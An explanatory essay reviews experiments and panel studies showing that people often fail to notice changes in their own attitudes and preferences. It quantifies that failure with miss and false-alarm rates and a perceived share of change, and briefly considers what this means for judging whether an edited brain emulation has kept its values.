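# People's blindness to changes in their own attitudes and choices

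## What does a person need in order to notice that their values have changed?

People's attitudes, preferences and personalities change over their lives, and they often fail to notice. Some even defend opinions or choices that were never theirs. Psychologists have studied this blindness in experiments on memory and persuasion, in surveys that follow the same people for years, and in patients whose illness or treatment has changed their character. It also bears on a proposal to copy human minds into software, because such a copy might one day have to say whether a change to its workings had altered what it cares about.

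*Do you remember changing your mind*, from Grand Valley State University, describes an experiment in which students rated one of their beliefs on a nine-point scale and later read an article that either supported or contradicted it. Those who read a contradicting article moved towards the middle of the scale. When the students then tried to recall the belief they had held two months earlier, they gave answers much closer to their current belief. Wolfe, one of the researchers, concluded that people do not seem aware that their old and new views differ.

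### Attitudes, preferences, values and traits

An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as a tax or a politician. Researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. The students above rated a belief, which concerns what is true, rather than an attitude, but the method is the same. A preference puts one option above another, and researchers measure it by having people choose between options or rank them.

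A value is more general and lasts longer. It is a standard, such as honesty or loyalty, by which a person judges many things. Questionnaires on values typically ask how important each standard is as a guide in the respondent's life. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) describes personality as characteristic and relatively stable patterns of affect, behaviour, cognition and desire. A trait is one of these patterns, such as impulsiveness. Psychologists measure traits with long questionnaires about habits and reactions, and often they also put the questions to an informant, meaning a partner, relative or friend who knows the person well.

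The experiments mostly concern attitudes and single choices, so they offer limited evidence about values. An experimenter can shift an attitude in an afternoon but has no acceptable way to change how much someone values honesty. An attitude can also change while the value behind it stays the same, as when someone who cares about fairness turns against a tax after learning who pays it. It is hard to guess whether people would notice a change of values more easily than a change of attitude. A new value should affect many judgements, which gives a person more chances to notice it. But people judge with their values, so someone who applies a new standard to her old opinions may think the standard is right without noticing that it is new.

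### Three requirements and four ways to fail

"I have not changed" is a claim about both the past and the present. To make it with good reason, a person needs to know what she thinks now, have a record of what she thought before, and compare the two. Suppose she rated a tax at 3 out of 9 in spring and rates it at 6 today. Her rating has changed by 3 points, but the change she can perceive is the difference between 6 and the rating she remembers giving. If she remembers giving a 6, she will say that nothing has changed, and her reasoning will be correct given the evidence she has.

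Any of these requirements can fail while the others hold. The simplest failure is losing the record. A person who has forgotten what she thought about the tax can accurately say that she doesn't remember, without misleading anyone.

Matters are worse when she unknowingly works out what she used to think from what she thinks now, because the result feels like a memory. This is the most likely reading of the nine-point experiment, and the same pattern appears in a study that Macmillan Learning, a textbook publisher, describes on its psychology blog. Students at Carnegie Mellon University gave their opinion on student control over the curriculum. A week later, the researchers induced them to write an essay against it, and their opinions shifted towards what they had written. The students then "remembered" having held the new opinion all along. Researchers have offered several explanations of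 why memory behaves like this, but under all of them the person is confident about what she used to think, when she would have had no answer if she had simply forgotten.

A person with an accurate record of their past values also needs to compare it with what they value now. A man may know that he voted against a tax ten years ago and that he would vote for it now, yet go for years without comparing the two, since he rarely has a reason to in daily life. A direct question or an old diary should be enough to make him do so.

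Damage to a person's capacity for self-assessment is harder to overcome. Neurologists use the term anosognosia when brain disease or injury leaves a patient unaware of his own deficit or change. A patient with a paralysed arm may insist that it moves normally, and showing him last year's medical notes will not help, because he misjudges the arm's present state.

In practice it can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Pham and colleagues (2015) gave personality questionnaires to forty people with advanced Parkinson's disease before and three months after they began deep brain stimulation, a treatment in which implanted electrodes deliver current to a chosen brain region. Relatives reported that the patients now showed more "lack of premeditation", the tendency to act without thinking about the consequences.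 De Haan and colleagues (2017) note in *Becoming more oneself?* that the patients rated themselves as unchanged on this trait.

The questionnaires asked the patients to describe themselves at each of the two times, so a faulty memory of how they used to be cannot easily explain the gap between their answers and their relatives'. Either the patients misjudged their present state or the relatives misjudged the patients. The relatives' result (P = 0.027) was one of many that the questionnaires could have produced, so it would be unwise to rely on it alone. The patients' self-descriptions did change, with lower scores for persistence and self-transcendence after the treatment. But the researchers, not the patients, compared the two sets of scores, and a patient can choose a lower number at follow-up without feeling they have become a different person.

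### Honest mistakes and lies

None of these failures involves deceit, because a person with a rebuilt memory believes what she says. Psychologists use the term "confabulation" for a sincere but false account of one's own reasons or past.

A lie and a false memory can look identical from outside. In 2015 the American news anchor Brian Williams had to withdraw a story about having been aboard a helicopter that came under fire in Iraq. Macmillan Learning's *"Lyin' Brian"?* leaves open whether he lied or had come to believe a false memory. Almut Hupbach of Lehigh University thinks he was more likely mistaken. Williams had earlier told the story correctly in public, he knew there were witnesses, and as a newsman he knew the consequences of false reporting, so a deliberate lie would have been strange. Her argument is reasonable, but it is about motive, and the earlier broadcasts prove only that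 the later story was false, not whether he believed it.

Precautions against lying therefore do little to guard against error. Pham and colleagues included the Lie scale of a standard personality questionnaire, which is meant to catch people who present themselves as improbably virtuous. It cannot detect a false answer that the respondent believes. Such sincere errors are not rare. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Past Imperfect*, nearly 40% of 6,313 participants in a study by Shazia Akhtar and colleagues dated their earliest memory to the age of two or younger, which is highly improbable given how little people retain from that period. These roughly 2,500 people were probably not all lying.

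### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Research on false memory does not justify dismissing every recollection. Diamond, quoted in the same article, says that a critic should give specific, evidence-based grounds for doubting a particular memory. To doubt a report of personal change, then, a critic needs to know how often such reports are wrong, and in which direction. There are four possible outcomes.

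| | Says "I have changed" | Says "I have not changed" |
|---|---|---|
| Did change | Hit | Miss |
| Did not change | False alarm | Correct report of stability |

A study that counts only the changes people miss can give a misleading picture of how well they notice change. Someone who always says he has changed will never miss a change, but his reports are worthless, as are those of someone who always says he hasn't.

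How much we learn from someone saying "I have not changed" depends on two rates. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of people who changed but say they did not. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of people who stayed the same but say they changed. By Bayes' rule, hearing the denial multiplies the odds that the speaker has changed by *m* / (1 − *f*). Suppose, for illustration, that *f* is 0.1 and the listener starts at even odds. If *m* is 0.6, the multiplier is about 0.67, and the listener should put the chance of change at 40%. If *m* is 0.05, the chance drops to about 5%. If *m* is 0.9, the multiplier is 1 and the chance stays at 50%.

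To place anyone in the table, a researcher has to know whether the person changed, which requires a measurement taken beforehand. If people are asked today what they think now and what they thought five years ago, both answers depend on their present state of mind. The nine-point experiment is informative because the researchers had the students' original ratings. Even such a baseline is noisy. People don't always give the same rating when asked the same question again, and those who first gave an extreme answer will on average move toward the middle the second time, even if nothing has persuaded them. A good study therefore also follows people whom nobody has tried to change. They show how much of the movement is noise, and they are the only people who can produce a false alarm.

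### Uploads and edits

An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a person's brain reproduced in software closely enough to think and act as that person would. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes the most likely route, in which microscopes scan the tissue, software reconstructs the network of neurons, and a computer runs the resulting model. An edit is a deliberate change to an upload's simulated brain, such as one meant to improve its abilities. Linssen and Koene give the example of replacing all the neurons of one type with a variant from a library, region by region, while the model is running.

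In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) draw a distinction between simulation and emulation that bears on self-reports. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make something up, while a true emulation would find the memory or report that it has none.

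Nobody is close to building a model of a whole human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons, and found that no one had recorded that share of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest attempts recorded about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans*. Complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals such as the worm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

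Most of the attention has since gone to the fruit fly. The start-up Eon Systems claims to have connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that it had not released the new part of the work. In September 2026, a newly released map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system set off a trend of virtual flies that played video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* puts the map at over 166,000 neurons. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind the virtual flies and found that most of the demonstrations he could trace do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He writes that nobody has uploaded a fly. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating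 a human brain is a few decades off.

People already discuss what uploads would value because some hope to use uploads to make advanced AI safer. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) suggests that emulation could produce software intelligence that is aligned with humans simply because it comes from human brains. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a forum post that opposes the research on other grounds, grants that a finished upload could modify itself to become more intelligent and then help avert a catastrophe. The plan works only if the upload still has the values of the person it came from, and an edit large enough to make it much more intelligent might change those values.

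Asking an upload whether its values have changed is the obvious method, and an easy one. There may be no way to look directly, because, as Linssen and Koene note, researchers cannot yet generally read meaning from a record of neural firing. They propose batteries of tests that combine self-report with observed behaviour and reaction times. They also expect a faithful copy to keep the original's weaknesses, so a person with dyslexia would become an upload with dyslexia. By the same reasoning, a person who rebuilds her past opinions from her present ones would become an upload that does the same, even before anyone edited it.

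Linssen and Koene think it reasonable to expect that leaving a biological body would in itself change a person's personality, desires and goals, and they suggest running the first tests directly after the upload. Anyone isolating the effect of a later edit would need another baseline, measured after these changes had settled and before the edit began.

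## Do people remember what they believed before they were persuaded?

In the essay experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, published in 1970 as *Testing the self-perception explanation of dissonance phenomena*, Bem and McConnell collected students' original ratings, their current ratings, and the ratings they remembered giving. Later researchers used other topics and means of persuasion, but they still measured an attitude, changed it, and asked people to recall the original.

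### Writing against one's own view

Bem and McConnell led some of their essay writers to believe they could refuse, and gave others no choice. They did this because, according to a 1977 review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, people whom researchers ordered or heavily bribed to write such an essay kept their opinion, while those who believed they had chosen to write it usually moved towards the position they had argued.

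Among the students with free choice, the remembered rating correlated .98 with the final attitude and only .26 with the initial one, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. A student's opinion after the essay therefore predicted almost exactly what she would say she had thought a week before, and did so much better than her actual opinion from that time.

The students had to recall their old rating before they gave the new one. If they had given the new rating first, they might have simply repeated it as their old one, or matched the two to avoid contradicting themselves in front of the experimenter. They also knew that the experimenters had their first answers and could check, which gave them a reason to try hard to remember and made it risky to pretend their opinions hadn't changed.

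A drawback of this order is that the remembered rating may influence the final one. A student who has just said she used to be mildly in favour may give the same answer again to be consistent, and some of the .98 could come from that. This cannot explain the .26, because the students tried to remember their earlier rating before they gave a final one.

Fifty-one of the 62 essay writers had changed their attitudes, but only 14 reported any change. Five of those 14 either had not changed or named the wrong direction, and the other nine correctly reported how they had changed. Of the 48 who reported no change, at least 37 had changed.

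These counts suggest that a student's denial of change told the experimenters little about whether the student had changed. If the five mistaken students had all changed but got the direction wrong, then 37 of the 51 students who changed said they had not, as did all 11 who hadn't changed. A denial then multiplies the odds of change by roughly 0.73. If none of the five had changed, then 42 of the 51 who changed said they had not, as did six of the 11 who hadn't changed, and the multiplier is roughly 1.5. Eleven unchanged students are too few to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

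Control students reported their earlier opinions accurately, but this is weaker evidence of good memory than it seems, because a student whose opinion hasn't changed can get the right answer by reporting what she thinks now. The controls' opinions stayed fairly steady when nobody tried to change them, so the changes in the essay writers' opinions were not all random variation.

### An argument about school busing

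In *The perception of consistency in attitudes* (1973), Goethals and Reckman used an argument among peers instead of an essay. Nisbett and Wilson describe the study in detail. High school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, the practice of transporting children to schools further away to achieve racial integration. One or two weeks later, the researchers invited them to discuss busing in groups. Each group had three students who were all for busing or all against it, and a fourth who was secretly working for the researchers. His job was to keep arguing against the other three, using persuasive arguments he had ready.

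He persuaded most of the students who had favoured busing to come out against it, and those who had opposed it became much more moderate. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, and reminded them that the first questionnaire was on file and that they would check the answers. Control students were again accurate, but the former supporters remembered having been, on average, against busing, and more strongly against it than the former opponents remembered being.

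In that reversal, each group's memory of its old opinion had shifted towards its new one. Simple forgetting does not explain this. If the students had forgotten and guessed, the two groups' answers would have become more alike, but the groups would have had no reason to change places.

When the researchers explained the experiment afterwards, no student said that the discussion had changed his position. Most said that it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought. Some may have been embarrassed to admit that a classmate had persuaded them. The warning about checking should have discouraged them from hiding it, though a person who wants to appear consistent may take the risk.

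The questionnaire after the discussion used a different form of scale from the first. This kept students from repeating a number they remembered, but it also makes it hard to say how much of the change they missed, because all three ratings would need to be on the same scale.

### How much of the change do people notice?

The nine-point experiment on beliefs meets this condition. It is one of two that Wolfe and Williams ran with American undergraduates in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (2018). At the start of term, the students rated their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (complete disbelief) to 9 (complete belief). Only those with a clear opinion, at 1 to 3 or 7 to 9, could take part in the main part of the study. There were 128 of them in the first experiment and 117 in the second.

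Six to eleven weeks later, the students read one of two randomly assigned texts of about 1,900 words on the scientific evidence. One argued that spanking works and the other that it does not. After a memory test and other tasks on what they had read, the students rated their current belief on a separate sheet of paper. The experimenter took that sheet away and gave them another, on which they had to circle the number they had chosen at the start of term.

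Wolfe and Williams reversed the believers' ratings so that lower numbers always meant more extreme beliefs. In the first experiment, students who read the opposing text moved from 2.23 to 4.02 on average, but remembered starting at 3.58. This is a recall bias toward the present, the tendency to remember an earlier attitude as closer to the current one than it was.

The size of the bias can be expressed as the perceived share of change:

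perceived share of change = (current rating − recalled rating) / (current rating − original rating)

The fraction divides the change a person perceives by the actual change, so 1 means she notices all of the change and 0 means she notices none. The students who read the opposing text changed their belief by 4.02 − 2.23 = 1.79 points but perceived a change of 4.02 − 3.58 = 0.44 points. They therefore noticed about a quarter of the change (0.44 / 1.79 ≈ 0.25). The second experiment gives the same result.

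| Experiment and text read | Original | Current | Recalled | Perceived share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, opposing | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 0.25 |
| First, supporting | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0 |
| Second, opposing | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 0.25 |
| Second, supporting | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | −0.31 |

The share is useful only when attitudes have changed by a sizeable amount. In the second experiment, the attitudes of students who read a supporting text shifted by a third of a point, which was not statistically significant, and dividing by so small a number gives a meaningless share of −0.31. The share is undefined for anyone whose attitude did not change at all.

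A group average also does not show how individuals differ. A share of 0.25 could mean that everybody notices a quarter of the change, or that one person in four remembers perfectly and the rest remember nothing. The recalled ratings in the first experiment were about twice as spread out as the original ones, so the students did not all make the same error. In Bem and McConnell's counts, nine students noticed and some forty did not, which suggests that a minority may account for much of the average.

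Reading the text carefully and understanding its argument did not seem to help students remember what they had believed before it persuaded them. Wolfe and Williams tested how well the students recognised sentences from the text and had them answer questions about it. In the second experiment, they also asked students to list the evidence on both sides. None of these scores predicted how accurately a student remembered her earlier belief.

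### Extreme answers and noisy ratings

Selecting people with extreme opinions creates a problem because their later answers tend to be more moderate even without persuasion. This effect, called regression to the mean, also applies to the ratings they recall. A student whose usual view is 3, but who happened to tick a 2 at the start of term, may later recall a 3, which describes her earlier view better than her first rating did.

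The students who read a supporting text show how large the effect might be. Nothing in their text should have made them more moderate, yet in the first experiment both their current and their recalled ratings ended up 0.42 points nearer the middle. If the same drift affected those who read the opposing text, persuasion accounts for 1.37 of their 1.79 points of change and 0.93 of the 1.35 points of error in their recall. In that case, they noticed about 32% of the change due to persuasion. The same subtraction in the second experiment gives 38%.

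A third is probably a fairer figure than a quarter, but the correction is uncertain because a supporting text may have made its readers' views more extreme, which would hide part of the drift. A better comparison group would have read about an unrelated topic.

The supporting-text group also helps answer the objection that ordinary forgetting could pass for a bias toward present beliefs. Both groups started near the end of the scale, so errors of memory could hardly go anywhere except towards the middle, which is where the opposing text pushed people's beliefs. But both groups also had the same number of weeks in which to forget, so forgetting alone would have affected them equally. Instead, those who read the opposing text recalled a belief about one point more moderate than the others did in the first experiment, and 0.7 points more moderate in the second.

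Wolfe and Williams put more weight on a statistical analysis in which the text changes the belief and the changed belief distorts the memory. This analysis fits the data well, but it somewhat overstates the support for the hypothesis. They calculated both the change in belief and the error in memory by subtracting from the same original rating. Any noise in that rating makes both numbers too large or too small together, so the two would be related to some extent even if memory were unbiased. The simple comparison between the groups avoids this problem because the texts were assigned at random.

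### Does it matter which question comes first?

Unlike Bem and McConnell, Wolfe and Williams asked students for their current belief before asking what they remembered believing earlier, so the number students had just written down might have guided their next answer. *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs* (Hessler, Simon and colleagues, 2014) describes a student project in which the same research group tested this possibility. All the students read a text that contradicted their belief about whether television violence makes people violent. One group then rated their current belief first, and another started with the belief they remembered.

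The order of the questions made no significant difference. Students who gave their current rating first had changed by 2.51 points and misremembered their original belief by 1.47. Those who recalled their original belief first had changed by 2.73 points and misremembered it by 1.98. Assuming the errors were towards the new belief, the first group perceived about 41% of their change and the second about 27%, so recalling the original belief first led to slightly worse accuracy, if anything.

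In both groups, students' current beliefs predicted their remembered beliefs better than their original beliefs did. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because only students with extreme beliefs took part, so the original ratings varied too little to predict much.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Hessler and colleagues give 2.73 as the average change for both groups combined and for one of the groups alone, which cannot be right because the other group's average is 2.51. Wolfe and Williams make a similar error in their second experiment. They report the same overall average, 3.30, for current and recalled beliefs, but the separate averages for the two texts do not support that. None of this overturns the finding, but the exact shares are not reliable to two decimal places.

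Hessler and colleagues also had a third group, in which an experimenter told students their old rating before they gave a new one, supposedly to check that the data had been matched to the right person. These students changed by only 1.72 points. Perhaps they wanted to appear consistent, especially with the experimenter sitting beside them. They may also have treated the old rating as evidence of what they thought, and adjusted accordingly. In either case, reminding people of an old opinion can alter the opinion they now report, so a researcher who wants to measure both should not show people their old rating first.

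The more students misremembered their old belief, the less interested they were in reading more articles about television violence, on either side of the question. Hessler and colleagues suggest that people who know they have changed their minds before are more open to new information. The correlation was weak (−.26), and it could equally arise because people interested in a topic remember better what they used to think about it.

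### Small groups and essays

Bem and McConnell had only 15 or 16 students in each condition. With so few people, a correlation of .26 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.3 to .7. The students' real earlier opinions may therefore have shaped their memories much more than a correlation of .26 implies. The .98 correlation is estimated much more precisely, because even the low end of its range is above .9.

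Small groups have been a problem for the essay method in general. In one widely cited 1983 experiment, with ten people per condition, the effect of free choice on attitudes was 2.4 standard deviations, several times what is typical in social psychology. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated a version of that experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. People who freely chose to write against their own view ended up with much the same attitude as people who had no choice.

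This casts more doubt on the explanation for why Bem and McConnell's students changed their minds than on whether they noticed the change. Vaidis and colleagues did find that people who wrote against their own view shifted their attitudes more than people who wrote about something neutral, so there was still a change that the writers could fail to notice, even if freedom of choice had little to do with it.

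The doubt is more serious for a later experiment that used choice to distort memory. Students rated their attitude to a tuition increase, and two days later wrote an essay in favour of it, either by choice or because they had to. Those who chose to write it shifted further in favour of the increase, and were more likely to misremember both their original attitude and what the experimenter had told them to do. The researchers put this down to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts.

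To check whether one set of instructions was harder to remember, the researchers gave the same instructions to sixty other students but had them write against the increase, which did not conflict with their own view. Between two and four people in each group of 30 made an error on each memory question, with no significant difference between the groups.

A bias toward the present would produce the errors about the original attitude anyway, since the students who chose had changed more and had more to misremember. It is harder to explain the errors about the instructions this way. They suggest that people who have argued against their own view may also misremember how they came to do it. But the result depends on comparing students who chose with students who had to, and in the much larger replication, having a choice made no measurable difference to attitudes.

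The bias also appeared after people had a discussion with classmates or read one-sided texts, so it does not depend on essays. Hessler and colleagues cite similar results on toothbrushing and exercise. However, the work on spanking and television violence comes from a single research group, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Asking people directly whether they have changed

A researcher could ask people whether their opinion has changed instead of asking them to recall their earlier rating. Wolfe and Williams cite three sets of researchers who found that such answers did not reliably match the difference between people's earlier and later ratings.

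In those studies, people read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue, and many then said they had become more convinced of their original position. Psychologists call this attitude polarization and have used it as an example of how people twist balanced evidence to suit themselves. But participants' ratings before and after reading often show no such change. Wolfe and Williams suggest that some of the polarization reported in the literature may be participants misremembering what they used to believe.

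If they are right, people also report changes that never took place. After reading balanced arguments, some people say their views have moved when they have not. People persuaded by a one-sided text or a persistent classmate make the opposite error and say their views have stayed the same. A general tendency to deny change would explain only this second error. People may instead judge whether they have changed by what seems likely in the situation. Someone who has just read several good arguments for her own side may well assume that they strengthened her view.

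### Were these opinions worth remembering?

Wolfe and Williams needed people who could be persuaded, and they chose spanking as the topic partly because few undergraduates have children and most would have no firm commitment either way. But a student who has never thought about spanking may make up an answer while filling in the questionnaire. Two months later, she would have no earlier conviction to remember. Wolfe and Williams acknowledge this and suggest that the students may have been trying to recall beliefs that were weak to begin with.

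Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, gives a reason to expect different results for firm opinions. On the view she describes, people often cannot look up their own attitudes directly and have to infer them from whatever cues are available. Those cues should have less influence when the original attitude, and the information behind it, comes to mind easily. Someone who has defended a position for years has many memories of doing so, which should make it harder for her to believe that she always thought the opposite.

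Busing was a contentious public issue, and the control students' steady answers suggest that they had not simply made up their opinions on the spot. But a single conversation reversed most of the supporters, which suggests that they were not deeply committed. This is a limitation of persuasion experiments, because the opinions a researcher can change in an hour tend to be loosely held. Beliefs about spanking and television violence changed after about 1,900 words of text. An opinion formed over years would probably take more than that to change, and the person might well notice the effort.

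## How well do people judge how they have changed over the years?

Outside persuasion experiments, most people change their opinions slowly and have years to notice. Panel studies can detect these changes because researchers ask the same people the same questions at intervals, sometimes a decade apart. Researchers can then ask people what they used to think, or how much they believe they have changed, and check their answers against the earlier records.

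### Political opinions

In 1965 researchers began interviewing American high-school seniors and their parents about politics. In 1973 and 1982, members of the panel gave their positions on matters such as welfare spending and equality for women, and in 1982 they also recalled their positions from 1973. The political scientist Gregory Markus analysed the answers in 1986 and found that people's positions had been fairly stable over the nine years, but that people believed they had been even more stable (summarised in Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001, *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?*).

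Changes in party loyalty are easy to identify, because a person either names the same party twice or does not. Lowenthal and Loewenstein describe a 1980 paper by Niemi, Katz and Newman, who used an American panel interviewed in 1972 and 1976. About 78% of the panel reported the same loyalty both times, and 96% of them correctly said they had not changed. Among the 22% whose loyalty had changed, 91% also said they had not changed.

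These figures give a miss rate of 0.91 and a false-alarm rate of at most 0.04, so a denial multiplies the odds of change by about 0.95. A listener who knew only that 22% of people had changed would lower that estimate to 21% after hearing someone deny it. An admission is more informative. If everyone who did not deny a change claimed one, about 39% of those who claimed a change had really changed. That is well above 22%, but it would mean that most of them had given the same answer in both interviews.

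### Feelings about candidates in 2016

In *From Primary to Presidency*, 602 Americans rated four presidential candidates from 0 to 100 in May 2016, during the primary campaigns. Of these, 414 answered again just before the November election and 329 in January 2017. In both later surveys, they gave their current ratings and then tried to repeat their ratings from the previous survey.

Democrats who had wanted a nominee other than Hillary Clinton rated her at 42 on average in May and 51 in the autumn, when they remembered their May rating as 47. They perceived about 43% of the change. Republicans who had backed Donald Trump went from 84 to 77 in their ratings of him, remembered 80, and perceived about 47% of the change. These shares are higher than the quarter to a third in the experiments on spanking, perhaps because people had thought more about the candidates than students had about disciplining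 children. But they come from group averages, which conceal people who moved in opposite directions.

An analysis of all the individual ratings found the same bias. The current rating predicted the remembered one better than the original rating did, with standardised coefficients of .58 and .37. If nobody's feelings had changed, the original and current ratings would be equally noisy measures of the same feeling, and each would help to predict the remembered rating even without bias. Only the difference between the coefficients is therefore evidence of bias. Some of that difference may arise because people set the sliders for their current and remembered feelings in quick succession, although question order had no significant effect in the experiment on television violence.

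People who felt sure of their memories were no more reliable. The more accurate they thought their recall of May was, the more closely it followed their current feelings, though this effect was small.

They did much better at remembering whom they had supported. About nine in ten Democrats correctly recalled whether they had backed Clinton, and mistakes were about equally common in both directions. Among Republicans, 25% of those who had preferred someone else remembered backing Trump, while 13% of his supporters remembered backing someone else, but this difference could be due to chance. People can remember arguing for a candidate, but they are less likely to remember whether their warmth towards his rival was 42 or 51 points.

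In January the researchers explained how present attitudes can distort memories of past ones, and asked people whether this might have happened to them. Only 24% of the 326 who replied accepted that it might have, even though the researchers counted "I have no idea" as accepting it. The others said that their attitudes had not changed or that their memories were accurate, or did not discuss memory. One wrote that he felt more uncertain about Trump now but did not think this had affected his answers.

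The researchers put the question to everyone, including people whose feelings had hardly changed and who had good reason to say no, so the 24% is not the share of people who had changed and admitted it. Those who accepted the possibility showed slightly less bias in recalling their attitudes from May, but not in recalling those from the autumn. The explanation came after people had finished recalling their attitudes, so the study cannot show whether a warning beforehand would have helped.

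### Were the voters wrong, or the ratings?

Lowenthal and Loewenstein telephoned registered voters in Pennsylvania in August 1996 and again in October, and 163 people completed both interviews. Each person rated the importance of the environment, their support for a welfare reform, and the presidential candidates Bill Clinton and Bob Dole on scales from 0 to 100. In October the interviewers also asked them directly whether their views had changed in the past two months.

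On each topic, about half the voters had moved by at least 10 points, which Lowenthal and Loewenstein counted as a change, but between 73% and 87% said they had not changed. The rates in this table are calculated from Lowenthal and Loewenstein's published counts.

| Topic | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Effect of a denial on the odds of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare reform | 0.83 | 0.20 | × 1.03 |
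| Environment | 0.85 | 0.11 | × 0.95 |
| Clinton | 0.73 | 0.22 | × 0.93 |
| Dole | 0.75 | 0.29 | × 1.05 |

All four multipliers are close to 1, which means that voters who had changed were about as likely to deny it as voters who had not. They had done slightly better in August at predicting whether they would change, since their predictions were significantly related to whether they changed on the environment.

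However, a voter who says 60 in August and 70 in October may not have changed her mind. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Theory of Survey Response*, point out that two interviews cannot separate a real change of attitude from random fluctuation. Panels with three or five interviews can, because only a real change should persist. These panels suggest that almost all the instability in people's answers is random. If that is true of the Pennsylvania voters, many of those who denied having changed were right.

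Lowenthal and Loewenstein acknowledge the problem but think that much of the change was real. They point out that 28% of the ratings moved by at least 20 points and 7% by at least 50, and that change was related to what voters had predicted. Neither argument is conclusive. A person with no settled view of welfare reform could easily give answers 50 points apart, and if she knows this, she may also predict that her answer will differ next time.

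People who denied changing were also answering a different question from the one they answered with their ratings. Someone who goes from 95 to 85 still strongly supports the reform and may sensibly say that her view is the same. Her answer counts as a miss in the table, even though it doesn't show that she is blind to a change in her politics.

Persuasion experiments with a comparison group are less vulnerable to this problem. Panel studies, however, capture ordinary changes, often in people who have cared about the subject for years. Several ratings before and after a change would be best, but most available studies have only one of each.

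### What people want in a partner

In 2006, 382 single people in a Berlin speed-dating study rated how important 58 characteristics were in an ideal partner, from 1 to 5. About 13 years later, Driebe, Stern and colleagues questioned 204 of them again (*Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, 2023). They grouped the characteristics into eight broad preferences and asked participants whether each had become more or less important.

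Driebe and colleagues asked participants to think back to what they had wanted when they first took part. To help them remember, the researchers first showed them that date and a calendar they had filled in with the places they had lived, their jobs and other important events. People usually have less help than this, yet about half the participants reported no change on most of the preferences.

| Preference for a partner's... | Reported no change | Correlation of perceived with measured change |
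|---|---|---|
| Family orientation | 37% | .45 |
| Creativity | 55% | .24 |
| Vitality and attractiveness | 54% | .21 |
| Warmth and trustworthiness | 60% | .20 |
| Adventurousness and confidence | 49% | .18 |
| Humour | 70% | .14 |
| Status and resources | 53% | .09 |
| Intelligence | 74% | .09 |

The average correlation between reported and measured change is .20. Across a large group this is a real but weak relationship, and it is little help in judging how any one person has changed. Suppose a man reports that attractiveness has become more important to him, and his answer is one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread) above the average answer. The best guess is that his measured change is about a fifth of a standard deviation above average, or roughly 0.12 points on the five-point scale. Knowing his answer reduces the typical error in guessing his change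 from 0.59 points to 0.58.

If reported and actual changes both follow a normal distribution, a person who reports an above-average shift towards some preference has a 56% chance of having made one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For family orientation, where the correlation between reported and actual change is .45, the chance is about 65%.

A correlation also leaves out errors that everyone shares. If everyone's estimate of their own change were too low by the same amount, the correlation could still be perfect. On average, participants thought that a partner's status and money had become less important to them, but their ratings of the importance of these had risen. Driebe and colleagues suggest that people might not want to admit to caring about money, or might not notice that a higher standard of living has raised their expectations.

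Family orientation may stand out because people had an obvious event to reason from. Those who had children, or intended to, gave it more weight than before, while those who did not gave it somewhat less. A mother can infer that family matters more to her than it did when she was single without remembering her earlier preferences. Her answer will often be right, but this method would not work for a change with no visible cause. Changes in this preference were also larger and more varied than changes in the others, which makes them easier to detect in a correlation.

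### How noise lowers the correlation

Even people with perfect insight would not have reached a correlation of 1, because measured change is one noisy rating minus another. The difference contains the noise of both ratings, while whatever is stable in the person cancels out. A change score can therefore be unreliable even when both ratings are reliable.

Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not noise. When two ratings are equally reliable and equally spread out, the reliability of the change between them is

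reliability of change = (reliability of a rating − correlation between the ratings) / (1 − correlation between the ratings)

In the Berlin study, the ratings had an average reliability of about .79, estimated from how well answers to related items agreed, and the two ratings made 13 years apart had an average correlation of .42. The change scores therefore had a reliability of about (.79 − .42) / (1 − .42) = .64.

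The noise then shrinks the correlation between perceived and measured change:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measured change × reliability of perceived change)

If people's reports of their own change contained no noise, perfect insight would have produced a correlation of √.64 = .80, and the observed .20 would correspond to a true correlation of .25. But each report came from a single question, and answers to single questions are seldom very reliable. If their reliability was .5, which is only a guess, perfect insight would have produced a correlation of .57, and the true correlation would be about .35.

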